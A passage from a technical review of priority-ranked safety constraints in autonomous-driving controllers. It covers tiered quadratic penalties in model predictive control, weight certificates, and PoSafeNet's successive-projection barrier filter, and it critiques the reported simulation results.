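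With quadratic penalties, a designer can instead accept a small tolerance. In this example, a weight of 198 keeps the speed violation to 0.01. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* builds a tolerance into the ranking. It treats all risks below a rule's threshold as equally acceptable, then compares the options by the next rule.

### Nine rule families in four tiers

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, describe W-SQP, a planner with widely spaced quadratic weights. They developed it at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. W-SQP uses model predictive control without CBFs. It plans 3 seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds and directly limits the predicted positions, speeds and accelerations. Its results are therefore evidence about weighting but not about barrier conditions.

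The planner sorts nine families of rules into four tiers.

| Tier | Rule families | Weight on the squared slack |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | collision avoidance, road boundary | 100,000,000 |
| Regulation | speed limit, traffic lights, staying on the route | 100,000 |
| Comfort | braking, jerk, lateral acceleration | 100 |
| Efficiency | headway | 1 |

Only the limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints. Collision avoidance is soft, so the planner can accept a plan that passes too close to another road user if the alternatives have a higher total penalty. In the tests, it relaxed the collision constraint on 2.5% of steps, the road boundary constraint on 4.9% and the route constraint on about 17%.

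The planner ranks headway below comfort, whereas the early CBF cruise controllers treated it as a hard constraint. The low weight compensates for a crude headway rule, which measures the distance to nearby vehicles in every direction. At 15 m/s, any tracked vehicle within 22.5 metres triggers the rule, so a high weight would push the car away from traffic beside it.

All the rules in a tier share one slack at each time step. A whole plan therefore has 120 slacks, whereas without sharing, collision avoidance alone would need 90, and the smaller program is faster to solve. But once one rule needs the slack, the others in its tier can use it without adding to the penalty. The collision rule compares squared distances and requires 3 metres between centres, so at 2.5 metres it needs a slack of 9 − 6.25 = 2.75. The same slack would let the car exceed its road-boundary limit by 2.75 metres. Hajieghrary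 and colleagues acknowledge that the tiers mix units, and suggest dividing each violation by the threshold for its rule.

Hajieghrary and colleagues say the weights provide "a priority bias, not lexicographic priority preservation". A strict sequence would have required several nonlinear optimisations in every cycle. They chose quadratic over linear penalties because squared slacks give the solver a smooth, curved objective and avoid the ambiguous multipliers that linear penalties can produce at their threshold. They report that the quadratic form made the solver markedly more robust over 28,131 solves. They accept that small violations are barely penalised, and leave a linear version for future work.

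W-SQP replans ten times a second, so it has 100 milliseconds for each plan. On a workstation, the median solve took 28 milliseconds and the longest took 104. The researchers set the solver to stop after 90 milliseconds, but it checks this limit only between iterations, so a solve can run over. Without the limit, the longest solve took 5.74 seconds.

The solver reached the limit on 11.9% of solves and returned its best plan so far. Such a plan can be physically inconsistent. In one case, the predicted next position was 15.5 metres from where the planned command would have taken the car. The planner therefore takes only the first command from the plan and uses the vehicle model to calculate the car's next position, which makes the movement physically possible but not necessarily safe.

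### How the planner compared with human drivers

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested W-SQP in Waymax, a simulator that uses recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They chose 150 complex scenes of about 19 seconds each, in which simulated drivers responded to the car. For comparison, they replayed the recorded human drive in each scene. A separate program checked 25 rules at every step and calculated how often the car complied with each.

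On 16 safety and regulatory rules, W-SQP's compliance averaged 0.04 percentage points below the human's (95% confidence interval −1.07 to +0.52). Two simpler planners were about 2 points below the human. W-SQP did much worse on two other rules, which measure how closely the car follows the recorded path. Hajieghrary and colleagues exclude them from the main comparison because a car can drive well on a different path.

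Although the average change was near zero, compliance fell by 2.9 points for keeping off surfaces the car should not cross, 2.3 for the speed limit and 2.1 for staying on the drivable surface. Gains elsewhere, such as 2.6 points for headway and 1.9 for lateral clearance, offset these losses. But a ranking would not let better headway make up for leaving the road, so the average is a poor measure of whether the planner follows its priorities. Some of the headway gain may come from the comparison itself, because a replayed human drive can't react to the simulated traffic.

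The three losses occurred mainly in scenes where the car strayed far from the recorded path, averaging 4.8 points in the half of scenes with the most divergence and zero in the other half. Hajieghrary and colleagues attribute them to the car recovering its position in the hardest scenes. The shared slack may also contribute, because a car that has left its route can exceed the speed limit without extra penalty.

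W-SQP also used information that a car on the road would not have. It used the recorded human path as a weak guide and as the centre of its route constraint, and the simulator gave it the exact positions of other road users.

The best evidence for tiered weights comes from tests that changed only the weights, though the effects are small. Setting all four to 10,000 increased the average difference between the planner and the human on the 16 rules from −0.04 to −0.91 points. Setting them all to 100 million gave −1.03, so heavier penalties alone didn't help. In a further test on 40 scenes, widening the ratio between neighbouring tiers from 1 to 1,000 while keeping the overall size of the weights constant reduced the difference from −1.08 to −0.68.

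### When weights reproduce strict priority

A second paper from the same group, *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026), establishes when a weighted sum gives exactly the same answer as strict ranking in convex problems. In a convex problem, any mix of two allowed commands is also allowed, and its costs and violations are no greater than the same mix of the two commands' costs and violations. A CBF filter's quadratic program is convex, so the theory applies to filters as well as planners.

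The main theorem treats each command as a point whose coordinates are its violation at each priority level and its performance cost. A choice of weights defines a flat surface through the point for the command that strict priority would choose, and every point on that surface has the same weighted total. The weights reproduce strict priority if and only if no available command lies on the side where the total is lower.

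With linear penalties and linear constraints, the weights that pass this test form a region with flat sides, and a small linear program can check any given set. The three-constraint example is simple enough to work out by hand. If all three constraints are soft with linear penalties, and the order is obstacle, lane, speed, the weights w give the strict answer (1, −1) exactly when

w_lane ≥ w_speed and w_obstacle ≥ w_speed + 2

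Weights of 12, 10 and 10 are enough, even though two are equal. If speed ranks above the lane, the speed and obstacle weights must each exceed the lane weight by at least 4. A speed weight of 1 and a lane weight of 0.01 therefore fail, despite their ratio of 100 to 1. A speed weight of 104 works with a lane weight of 100 if the obstacle weight is also at least 104.

Quadratic penalties can't reproduce the strict answer exactly when anything pushes against a constraint that the strict answer just satisfies. The slope of a squared violation is zero where the violation is zero, so the penalty exerts no force until the command crosses the constraint's edge. For a constraint with multiplier λ and a large weight w, the remaining violation is about λ/(2w). The speed constraint had a multiplier of 4, so its violation is about 2/w, which agrees with the earlier formula 2/(2 + w) when w is large. W-SQP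 uses quadratic penalties, so no finite weights can make it exact in such cases.

The choice between linear and quadratic penalties may have a modest practical effect. Hajieghrary and colleagues compared the two in nuPlan, a driving simulator, using a controller with three ranked levels: safety, legal rules and comfort. Quadratic penalties increased comfort violations, but the researchers found no clear difference at the safety levels.

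### Weights that soon stop working

To find the weights, Hajieghrary and colleagues solved the strict sequence for sample moments from recorded drives and calculated which linear weights would give the same answer. For each type of scene, they chose weights from the middle of the region of matching weights. The method worked for 11 of 14 types. In nine of the 11, the weights were nearly equal, with ratios of 1:1:1 or about 2:1:1, whereas engineers might typically choose 100:10:1.

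Equal weights were often sufficient, but not always necessary. In three of the nine scene types, the result was the midpoint of the allowed range, 1 to 100 million, so many different weights would have worked. A separate check gives stronger evidence against the usual weights of 1,000, 100 and 10, which set the comfort weight to 10. In two scene types, it had to be at least 89. Even the lowest-ranked rules have to outweigh the performance goal, and a designer who spaces the levels widely may set the last weight too low.

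Weights that reproduce the strict priority order at one moment can fail soon afterwards. In the three-constraint example, weights of 15, 14 and 10 for obstacle, lane and speed give the strict answer (1, −1). Once the car is close enough for braking to be only half as effective, the obstacle constraint becomes u₁ − 0.5u₂ ≥ 2 and the strict answer is (1, −2). The same weights now give (1, 0), which satisfies the lane and speed constraints but violates the obstacle constraint by one unit. A much larger obstacle weight or a hard obstacle constraint would prevent this, but the car would then leave its lane instead of braking. When braking is only a hundredth as effective and the car can brake by at most 5 units, the lane weight would have to be about 2,000 to reproduce the strict order.

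Hajieghrary and colleagues found the same problem in recorded traffic. When they sampled scenes every 2.5 seconds, no single set of weights worked at every sampled moment for any of the 14 types. When they sampled one drive every 0.1 seconds, exact weights from one moment still worked at the next in only 9 of 82 cases, and none worked for longer than 0.3 seconds. The constraints that determined the answer changed at almost every step.

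In the simulator, the calculated weights brought the controller closer to strict priority than the usual weights did. The share of its legal-rule violations that matched those of the strict controller rose from 23% to 46%. But overall results under the ranking were mixed, with the calculated weights doing better in five scenes, worse in four and the same in two.

The researchers also tried a controller that uses the calculated weights but switches to the strict sequence when the pattern of satisfied levels changes. The pattern changed in only 55% of the cases where the weights had stopped being exact, and the controller ran the full sequence on 35% of steps. Even so, this controller did better under the ranking than the purely strict one in nine of 11 scenes and worse in one. Hajieghrary and colleagues treat this result as exploratory and suggest that the strict controller may do worse because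 it accounts only for the current instant.

None of these versions was fast enough to use in a car. The median time per step was 1.14 seconds with weights alone, 6.10 seconds with switching and 10.85 seconds with the full sequence, all in unoptimised research code.

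## Correcting for one constraint after another: how PoSafeNet uses a partial order

Solving a strict sequence of optimisations can take longer than a car has during a conflict, and penalty weights only approximate a ranking. Wong and colleagues avoid both problems in PoSafeNet, whose neural network ends in a safety filter that needs only a partial order of the constraints. The filter corrects the command for one constraint at a time, from the lowest priority to the highest, and computes each correction with a single formula.

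### One formula per constraint

For a constraint A·u ≥ c, the filter uses the same formula as a filter with a single barrier, but applies it to whatever command the previous correction produced:

Π(u) = u + [max(0, c − A·u) / ‖A‖²] Aᵀ

The shortest way into a half-space is along the normal, at right angles to the edge. Moving the command u by λAᵀ, where Aᵀ is A written as a column, raises A·u by λ‖A‖². Making up a shortfall of c − A·u therefore requires λ = (c − A·u)/‖A‖². This operation is a projection, and a chain of them is successive projection.

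In the three-constraint example, the obstacle ranks first, the lane second and speed third. The filter starts with speed. The nominal command (0, 0) satisfies the speed and lane constraints, so those two projections leave it unchanged. It falls 2 units short of the obstacle constraint, whose normal (1, −1) has a squared length of 2, so the filter adds the normal once and returns (1, −1), which matches the strict answer.

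The last constraint in the chain always holds because no later correction can undo it, so the most important constraint has to come last. If the filter corrected for the obstacle first and speed last, it would go from (0, 0) to (1, −1) and then to (1, 0), which misses the obstacle requirement by one unit. *LOCU* (2026), a paper on training policies under several constraints, also describes how the result depends on the order when two constraints are active and their normals are not perpendicular.

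### The network around the formula

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) applied a projection formula to a neural network's output, but assumed that at most one constraint would need correcting at a time. *BarrierNet* (2021) used quadratic programs instead, and let training determine how strict the barriers were. PoSafeNet returns to the projection formula and handles several constraints by applying it to one after another.

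The network has several output branches, called heads. Each head proposes its own nominal command and applies the projections in its own fixed order, which is a linear extension of the designer's partial order. In a test with three unranked obstacles, Wong and colleagues used six heads, enough for all six possible orders. A larger partial order may have too many linear extensions to include them all, so they choose a small set and report little benefit from adding more.

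PoSafeNet can combine its heads in two ways. The "hard" version selects one head, using Gumbel-softmax, a technique that lets the network learn during training which head to favour. The "mixture" version averages the heads' commands with learned weights. In the equations, these weights are the same in every state, so the trained controller always uses the same head or the same weighted average, although Wong and colleagues describe the choice as adapting to the situation. Any adaptation to the scene has to come from the nominal commands.

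PoSafeNet learns by imitating an expert's commands. During training, the error has to pass backwards through the filter to reach the rest of the network, and the formula makes this easy. If a projection leaves the command unchanged, the error signal passes through unchanged too. If it corrects the command, it removes the part of the signal that lies along the constraint's normal, because changing the nominal command in that direction would not change the output.

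Training also sets the gain κ in each constraint's barrier condition, b′ ≥ −κb. The constraint remains a half-space for any gain, so the projection formula still applies. Each gain is the same in all states, whereas the earlier driving network of Xiao, Wang and colleagues adjusted its gains for each camera image.

### A command at every step

Successive projection returns a command even when the constraints conflict, as long as no constraint's normal vector is zero. Wong and colleagues tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that had to pass three round obstacles, in 100 runs with random disturbances. For three networks that used quadratic programs without slack, the programs had a solution at every step in only 35%, 44% and 78% of runs. PoSafeNet produced a command at every step of every run, and its robot never entered an obstacle.

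Adding slack raised two of the other networks to 83% and 100%, while the third failed to train. The network that reached 100% also avoided every obstacle, but it finished an average of 15.4 units from the goal, compared with 11.0 for the hard version of PoSafeNet and 12.4 for the mixture.

PoSafeNet was also much faster. A run took 0.28 seconds with the hard version and 1.5 seconds with the mixture. The networks with one quadratic program took between 5.5 and 7.5 seconds, and the one with a quadratic program in every head took 36 seconds.

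In a second test, a two-jointed arm had to avoid an obstacle and keep the angle between its links within limits, with the joint limits ranked higher. The demonstrations did not account for the joint limits, so the network could not have learned them by imitation. PoSafeNet kept the arm within its joint limits and clear of the obstacle throughout. Neither requirement had to be relaxed for the other, so the test provides little evidence about the ranking.

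The speed advantage depends partly on the comparison, which used a general-purpose solver. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (Goel, 2026) describes an exact alternative for small problems. When a command has two components, at most two constraints are needed to determine the nearest safe command. A filter can therefore try the nominal command, each constraint alone and each pair, and stop when a candidate passes a simple test. For the seven barriers of the four-level driving hierarchy, that makes at most 29 candidates, each with its own formula. But this search finds nothing when the constraints conflict. Successive projection still produces a command in those cases, which is a stronger reason to use it than speed alone.

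### What the partial order guarantees

Wong and colleagues call a controller's behaviour poset-respecting if it enforces the constraints in a linear extension of the partial order, and if a constraint is broken only through enforcing another of strictly higher priority. Their main theorem says that successive projection has this property under a non-interference condition:

for any two unranked constraints i and j, if u satisfies i, then Π_j(u) also satisfies i, and the same holds with i and j exchanged

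Once the filter has corrected for constraint i, that constraint holds. Every later constraint in the chain either outranks i or has no ranking relative to it. The condition ensures that correcting for an unranked constraint doesn't break i, so only correcting for a higher-ranked one can.

The published proof is slightly too strong, because it also rules out the possibility that correcting for a lower-ranked constraint breaks a higher-ranked one partway through the chain, which can happen. If the obstacle ranks below speed, correcting for the obstacle first gives (1, −1), which breaks the speed constraint until the filter corrects for speed. The final command still has the property stated in the theorem.

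Checking the condition for every possible command would be impractical, so Wong and colleagues give a sufficient test. Two half-spaces pass if the angle between their normals is at most 90°, so that A_i·A_j ≥ 0, and if some command satisfies both. A correction for j moves the command by λA_jᵀ, with λ ≥ 0, which changes A_i·u by λA_i·A_j. If this change is zero or positive, the correction can't make constraint i worse. The second condition is redundant when the first holds, because two half-spaces can only fail to meet if their normals point in exactly opposite directions.

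Roughly, two hazards pass the test if moving away from one also moves the car away from the other, or at least no closer to it. Two pedestrians straight ahead pass the test because braking helps with both. A cyclist on the left and a parked vehicle on the right fail it when the car is level with them, because steering away from one brings the car closer to the other.

This picture assumes that the commands move the machine equally well in every direction, which is not true of wheeled vehicles. In the wheeled-robot experiment, the commands are turning rate and forward acceleration, and turning changes the robot's sideways motion in proportion to its speed v. If two hazards are equally far ahead, one 45° to the left and the other 45° to the right, the product of the normals is proportional to 1 − v². The pair passes the test up to a speed of 1 and fails at higher speeds, although braking helps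 with both hazards at any speed.

### Left and right lane limits

The normals of the left and right lane limits point in exactly opposite directions, so the pair fails the test. Wong and colleagues say that constraints with opposing normals have to be ranked or merged, yet they leave the two lane limits unranked in their driving hierarchy and use them as a leading example of incomparable constraints. The arm's upper and lower joint limits also have opposite normals, although Wong and colleagues count the arm among the tasks designed to pass the test.

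The theorem still covers such pairs, because they can meet the non-interference condition without passing the test. A correction for the left limit moves the command only as far as the edge of that limit's half-space. If some command satisfies both limits, that edge lies inside the right limit's half-space, so the corrected command also satisfies the right limit.

No other arrangement works for half-spaces. If the normals form an obtuse angle but are not exactly opposite, some commands lie on the boundary of one constraint and violate the other. Correcting such a command to satisfy the second constraint always violates the first.

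With opposite limits, the order of correction makes no difference either. A command can break only one of the two limits at a time, and correcting for it does not break the other. All three unranked pairs in the four-level driving hierarchy are opposite limits. As long as each pair is compatible, all eight linear extensions turn a given nominal command into the same final command. The heads may still behave differently because they propose different nominal commands. Order matters for constraints such as those for several obstacles, whose normals can point in many directions.

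### A corollary that needs the condition

Before the theorem, the paper states a corollary that drops the condition and says that every linear extension gives poset-respecting safety, but the corollary's proof covers only ranked pairs. It can fail for an unranked pair. If the obstacle and speed constraints in the three-constraint example are unranked and speed is corrected first, the nominal command already satisfies the speed constraint, but the obstacle correction then returns (1, −1), which breaks it. This violates the definition because the obstacle constraint doesn't outrank the speed constraint.

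The corollary is therefore false as stated. It holds for a total order, which has no unranked pairs, and for a partial order that meets the non-interference condition. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their driving task may not meet this condition, and describe safety in that task as an empirical result.

### Constraints that yield without need

The paper's list of contributions includes a stronger claim than the definition supports, that "lower-priority constraints are violated only when necessary to enforce higher-priority ones". The definition restricts which constraint may cause a violation, but it does not require the violation to be necessary.

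If the example has no lane constraint and the obstacle ranks above speed, the command (2, 0) satisfies both remaining constraints. But successive projection returns (1, −1), which breaks the speed constraint by one unit. Goel explains this kind of failure by the sign of the dot product of the constraint normals. The nominal command breaks only the obstacle constraint, but the obstacle and speed normals have a dot product of −1, so correcting for the obstacle moves the command in the direction that breaks the speed constraint. The prioritised intersection of Arnström and Garofalo would keep both constraints, since they are compatible.

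With the lane constraint back in place, successive projection agrees with strict priority in four of the six possible orders.

| Priority, highest first | Successive projection | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|
| obstacle, lane, speed | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| obstacle, speed, lane | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |
| lane, obstacle, speed | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| lane, speed, obstacle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| speed, obstacle, lane | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
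| speed, lane, obstacle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The two methods give different results when the lane constraint ranks lowest. If the obstacle constraint ranks first, the filter gives (1, −1) whether the lane or speed constraint ranks second, because the nominal command satisfies both and the filter corrects for neither. If the order is speed, obstacle, lane, the filter violates the obstacle constraint but satisfies the lower-ranked lane constraint. All six results meet the definition because a higher-ranked constraint caused the violation in each case.

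Which lower-ranked constraint is violated depends on the direction of the obstacle constraint's normal, which changes as the car moves. Suppose the order is obstacle, lane, speed, and the car is so close to the obstacle that braking is only a fifth as effective as steering. The obstacle constraint is then u₁ − 0.2u₂ ≥ 2, and the filter returns about (1.92, −0.38). The car leaves its lane by 0.92 units, although the lane outranks speed and harder braking would have kept the car inside.

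In exchange, the command changes smoothly as the car draws level with the obstacle, whereas the strict controller's braking jumped at that point. Braking never exceeds one unit and fades gradually to zero. A projection also never moves two commands further apart, so a small change in the nominal command can't cause a large change in the output.

A designer can influence which constraint yields by penalising changes to some commands more heavily than others. Cai, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Control of a Hyper-redundant Robot via Adaptive Weighted Control Barrier Functions*, use such a weighted projection to rely less on the less accurate segments of a robot arm. If changes in acceleration are penalised 100 times as heavily as changes in steering, the filter in the original example returns about (1.98, −0.02), close to the strict answer when speed ranks above the lane. But the weights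 express a preference for steering over braking, which applies to every constraint in the chain, including ones for which braking would be the better response.

### Repeating the corrections

Cai and colleagues, who include all three creators of PoSafeNet, repeat the chain of projections several times at each step. They note that a later projection can bring back a violation that an earlier one removed. If any command satisfies all the constraints, repeated passes converge on one that does, though it may not be the one nearest to the nominal command.

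In the example without the lane, the second pass gives (1.5, −0.5) and the third (1.75, −0.25). Each pass halves the speed violation, so after ten passes it is about 0.002. Convergence slows as the normals get closer to opposite. If the angle between them were 170°, ten further passes would leave almost three quarters of the violation.

Ten passes took less than 0.6 milliseconds for the robot arm. For a cleaning task in a narrow space, Cai and colleagues used 500 passes, which took about 10 milliseconds.

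Repeating the corrections works badly in a real conflict because it weakens the ranking. In the three-constraint example with the obstacle ranked highest, every pass from the second onwards ends at (1.5, −0.5), whether lane or speed ranks next. Large equal penalties produce the same compromise, which replaces (1, −1), the right answer when the lane outranks speed. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a shared command exists and treating the constraints as equally important, although they correct for collisions last as a precaution.

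Another option would be to solve the ordinary quadratic program whenever it has a solution, and to use a single pass of projections only when the constraints conflict. Lower-ranked constraints would then be violated only in a conflict, but the command could jump when one begins. If the lane constraint allows 2 units of leftward steering, the quadratic program gives (2, 0). If it allows only 1.99, the constraints conflict and the projections give (1, −1).

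### Two obstacles and an average

Without the non-interference condition, successive projection guarantees only the last constraint in the chain. If several unranked constraints share the top level, each head protects a different one.

Suppose the car still has the original obstacle ahead on the right, but has almost reached another on the left, and there are no lane or speed constraints. The new obstacle's constraint is −2u₁ − u₂ ≥ 1, so steering right or braking helps satisfy it. Braking by 2 units satisfies both obstacle constraints, but the dot product of their normals is −1, so they fail the test.

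A head that corrects for the right-hand obstacle last returns (0.7, −1.3), which misses the requirement for the left-hand obstacle by 1.1 units. A head that corrects for the left-hand obstacle last returns (0.2, −1.4), which misses the requirement for the right-hand obstacle by 0.4. Each head is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint it corrects for last, but the average of the two commands, (0.45, −1.35), breaks both constraints, by 0.55 on the left and 0.2 on the right.

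Averaging was safe in the same group's earlier network, *ABNet* (Xiao, Wang and Rus, 2024), because every head solved a quadratic program that enforced all the constraints. Each constraint limits commands to a half-space, and an average of commands from a half-space stays inside it, so the averaged command also satisfies every constraint. In PoSafeNet, this argument covers only the constraints that every head satisfies. If there is a single constraint at the top, every head satisfies it, so averaging can't break it. Wong and colleagues state that, outside such cases, the mixture is a way to improve performance and carries no formal guarantee. Selecting a single head avoids the problem of averaging, but that head may still violate one top-level constraint to satisfy another.

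### Actuator limits and weak controls

The projection formula doesn't limit the size of the command. If the car's brakes can't bring u₂ below −0.5, the filter may output (1, −1), but the car will carry out (1, −0.5). The left-hand side of the obstacle constraint is then 1.5 instead of the required 2, although the car could satisfy the constraint with (1.5, −0.5). Adding the brake limit to the chain as the highest constraint doesn't help, because projecting onto it also gives (1, −0.5).

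Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, solve this problem exactly for a single barrier. When a command reaches its limit, their method fixes it there and shares the remaining correction among the other commands. In the example, steering takes over the missing half unit. If the nominal command is within the limits, the method needs at most as many passes as there are commands, so two for a car with steering and acceleration. To check quickly whether a solution exists, they set every command to the limit that helps most and test whether the constraint holds. Using this method for PoSafeNet's last projection would protect the highest-ranked constraint whenever the actuators can satisfy it.

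With several barriers, a filter can alternate between correcting for the actuator limits and correcting for the other constraints. The filter in *Safe Sliding Mode Control for Marine Vessels Using High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2025) starts from a command within a ship's actuator limits and makes a few passes over the barriers, until all the constraints hold to within a set tolerance. This again requires the constraints to be compatible.

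The formula also divides by ‖A‖², so a constraint that the commands barely affect can produce a very large correction. *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers* (Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés, 2023) examines two simple machines whose position and velocity must stay inside a circle. As with the inverted pendulum, the difficult state occurs when the machine is momentarily still at the edge of its permitted position. Near that state, the first machine's correction can jump from 0 to about 1, but it stays bounded. The second machine's actuator weakens as the machine slows down, so its correction grows without limit. Alyaseen and colleagues prove that the location of such jumps depends only on the safe set, so training PoSafeNet's gains cannot remove them.

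A slow car has this problem with its lane limits, because steering moves a car sideways only while it is rolling. Suppose the car has left its lane to avoid an obstacle and has almost stopped, parallel to the lane and half a metre outside it. With both barrier constants equal to 1, the lane condition requires a sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s² back towards the lane. If the normal's length has shrunk to 0.05, the formula gives a steering rate of 10 radians per second, far more than a car can deliver. The filter passes this command to the obstacle projection, which removes only as much of it as the obstacle constraint requires. Adding a small constant to ‖A‖² would keep the command finite, but the correction would stop short of the half-space, even for the top-ranked constraint.

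## Right order, wrong order and four levels: PoSafeNet in simulated driving

Wong and colleagues tested PoSafeNet in VISTA, the simulator that Xiao and colleagues had used for their camera-based network in 2022. PoSafeNet receives a 45-by-155-pixel image from a front camera and outputs a steering rate and an acceleration. It learned from about 400,000 images, each paired with an expert's command. The expert was a model predictive controller that had access to the exact positions of the parked vehicles it had to avoid.

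In each of 100 test runs, the car starts on a straight road within half a metre of the lane's centre line. One obstacle stands 20 to 30 metres ahead and another 30 to 40 metres beyond it, each between 0.1 and 1.5 metres to one side of the centre line. The obstacles don't move, so the test doesn't cover oncoming traffic or pedestrians who step into the road. Obstacle avoidance ranks above the left and right lane limits, which are not ranked against each other.

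Both versions of PoSafeNet, the "hard" one that selects a single head and the mixture that averages several, completed all 100 runs without a collision. That result is consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 3%. Wong and colleagues count any run without a collision as a pass, so a car that stopped in front of an obstacle would pass. In their sample trajectories, the car drives around the obstacles, but they don't report how often it did so.

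### Networks without a ranking

The networks in the comparison share the same image-processing layers and differ in how they enforce safety. The plain network has no safety filter. BarrierNet ends in one quadratic program with trainable barriers, and ABNet averages the commands of several such programs. DFBNet also solves a quadratic program, but training doesn't adjust its barriers. DFBNet is named after the deep forward-backward networks of *Safe Optimal Control Using Stochastic Barrier Functions and Deep Forward-Backward SDEs* (2020). None of these networks ranks its constraints, so Wong and colleagues ran BarrierNet, ABNet and DFBNet both with and without lane limits.

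| Network | Lane limits | Runs without collision | Time outside lane | Worst lane margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | none | 15% | 1.9% | −1.90 |
| BarrierNet | unranked | 0% | 0% | 0.07 |
| BarrierNet | none | 100% | 28.9% | −4.23 |
| ABNet | unranked | 25% | 6.6% | −0.03 |
| ABNet | none | 100% | 31.4% | −2.24 |
| DFBNet | unranked | 100% | 37.7% | −2.62 |
| DFBNet | none | 100% | 37.9% | −2.78 |
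| PoSafeNet, one head | below obstacle | 100% | 36.7% | −0.63 |
| PoSafeNet, averaged | below obstacle | 100% | 19.9% | −0.93 |

The lane margin is the distance from the car to the lane limit, apparently in metres, and it is negative when the car is outside the lane. Runs end at a collision, so a network that crashes early has little time to leave its lane.

BarrierNet hit an obstacle in every run with the lane limits and in none without them. With the limits, the car came within 0.07 of its lane edge but never crossed it. ABNet showed nearly the same pattern. Both results are consistent with the lane limits stopping the car from steering far enough around the obstacles.

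DFBNet doesn't fit this account. With the lane limits in place it had no collisions, and removing the limits changed almost nothing. It spent over a third of its time outside the lane either way, and it stayed farther from the obstacles than any other network. A car controlled by an unranked quadratic program therefore doesn't always crash when lane limits and obstacles compete, although this one avoided crashing by leaving its lane.

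The pass rates overstate PoSafeNet's advantage over the networks without lane limits. With one head, PoSafeNet's car was outside its lane 36.7% of the time, more than with BarrierNet or ABNet. The ranking seems to have reduced how far the car strayed, since its worst margin was −0.63, compared with −4.23 for BarrierNet and −2.24 for ABNet. Averaging the heads cut the time outside the lane to 19.9% on the same kind of road. The single head therefore broke the lane rule for longer than the obstacles required, which PoSafeNet's definition of respecting a partial order allows.

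### The same networks in earlier tests

The comparison probably put BarrierNet and ABNet at a disadvantage. Without lane limits, all three barrier networks were out of the lane roughly 30% to 40% of the time, so the expert they imitated had probably left it too. With the limits in force, the networks had to learn from commands that the limits forbade. In 2022, Xiao and colleagues required the expert's commands to satisfy every safety constraint and actuator limit, so that BarrierNet's optimisation problem would have a solution during training.

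They had also proposed a way for lane keeping to yield on roads with several obstacles. On an empty road, their design places the discs that normally cover obstacles beside the road, where they keep the car from driving off it. When an obstacle appears, a disc covers it instead, and the car may leave the road to avoid a collision. Placing the barriers this way creates a simple form of priority, which a permanent pair of lane limits rules out.

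When Xiao and colleagues introduced ABNet in 2024, they tested the same kinds of network in VISTA and got very different results:

- The plain network passed the obstacle in 94% of runs and crashed in 6%.
- BarrierNet passed in 33% and crashed in 3%.
- DFBNet passed in 39% and crashed in 4%.
- ABNet passed in 100%.

BarrierNet neither passed nor crashed in 64% of runs. It had learned to brake hard instead of steering, and the car got stuck in front of the obstacle.

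Much of the difference comes from how the two tests define a pass. The later test counts any run without a collision as a pass. By that definition, BarrierNet would have scored 97% in the 2024 test and DFBNet 96%, close to the 100% that both achieved in the later test without lane limits.

The plain network's results are harder to reconcile. It crashed in 6% of runs in 2024 and 85% in the PoSafeNet test. If the 2024 runs had only one obstacle, adding a second with the same risk would raise the rate to only about 12%. In the 2022 test, a plain network crashed in 53% of runs. An unfiltered network's score evidently depends heavily on its training and the test scenes, so the gap between 15% and 100% is a poor measure of what PoSafeNet's filter adds.

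Xiao and colleagues also tested BarrierNet on a full-size Lexus at a snow-covered test site, mostly with virtual obstacles and in a few runs with a real parked car. With the barriers, the Lexus left more room around an obstacle in one example and avoided a car that the unfiltered network would have hit in another. These were individual demonstrations without crash statistics, but PoSafeNet's driving results all come from simulation.

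### Putting the lane first

Wong and colleagues also trained a version of PoSafeNet with the priorities reversed, so that lane keeping ranked above obstacle avoidance. It crashed in 59% of runs and never left its lane. The version with the correct priorities did the opposite. This is the best evidence in the study that the ranking affects driving, because the two versions differ only in the order of their constraints. The result also matches the theory, in which the last constraint the filter corrects for is the one that holds.

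The wrong order need not have caused so many crashes, because a car that must stay in its lane can still brake. Suppose the three-constraint example has no minimum speed and the lane constraint forbids steering left, so that u₁ ≤ 0. Correcting for the obstacle gives (1, −1). Correcting for the lane then removes the steering without adding braking to compensate, which gives (0, −1) and misses the obstacle requirement by one unit. Braking harder, at (0, −2), would satisfy both constraints.

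A strict sequence of optimisations would find (0, −2) even with the lane constraint ranked first. Motional's controller, which also ranked the lane above progress, stopped behind a parked vehicle instead of hitting it. Some of the 59% may therefore come from correcting for one constraint at a time, and the test can't separate this effect from that of the ranking.

### A correct order that left the lane

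Another version ranks the obstacle highest and fixes the order of the two lane limits by hand. It had no collisions, but its worst lane margin was −6.15. If the unit is metres, the car went more than six metres past the edge of its lane. Avoiding the obstacles seems unlikely to have required this, since none stood more than 1.5 metres from the centre line.

Wong and colleagues say that the filter enforces obstacle avoidance first and uses up its control authority before it gets to the lane limits. This doesn't fit their procedure, which works from the lowest priority to the highest and so corrects for the obstacle last. The projection formula also has no fixed amount of control that an early correction could use up.

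The PoSafeNet paper attributes the hard version's better margin, −0.63, to that version's ability to learn which order suits the data. But the order of two opposite limits makes no difference as long as some command satisfies both, and the trained hard version always uses the same head. The order of the lane limits therefore can't explain why the two versions drive differently.

The difference more likely comes from training. A network with several heads has several nominal commands to choose from. Training may also have produced different barrier constants, or one run may have gone better than the other. Training each version several times would help to distinguish these explanations.

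The fixed order's car spent 32.0% of the time outside the lane, less than the hard version's 36.7%, even though Wong and colleagues count time outside the lane among the fixed order's faults. Its departures from the lane were rarer but much larger.

### Better driving with a weaker guarantee

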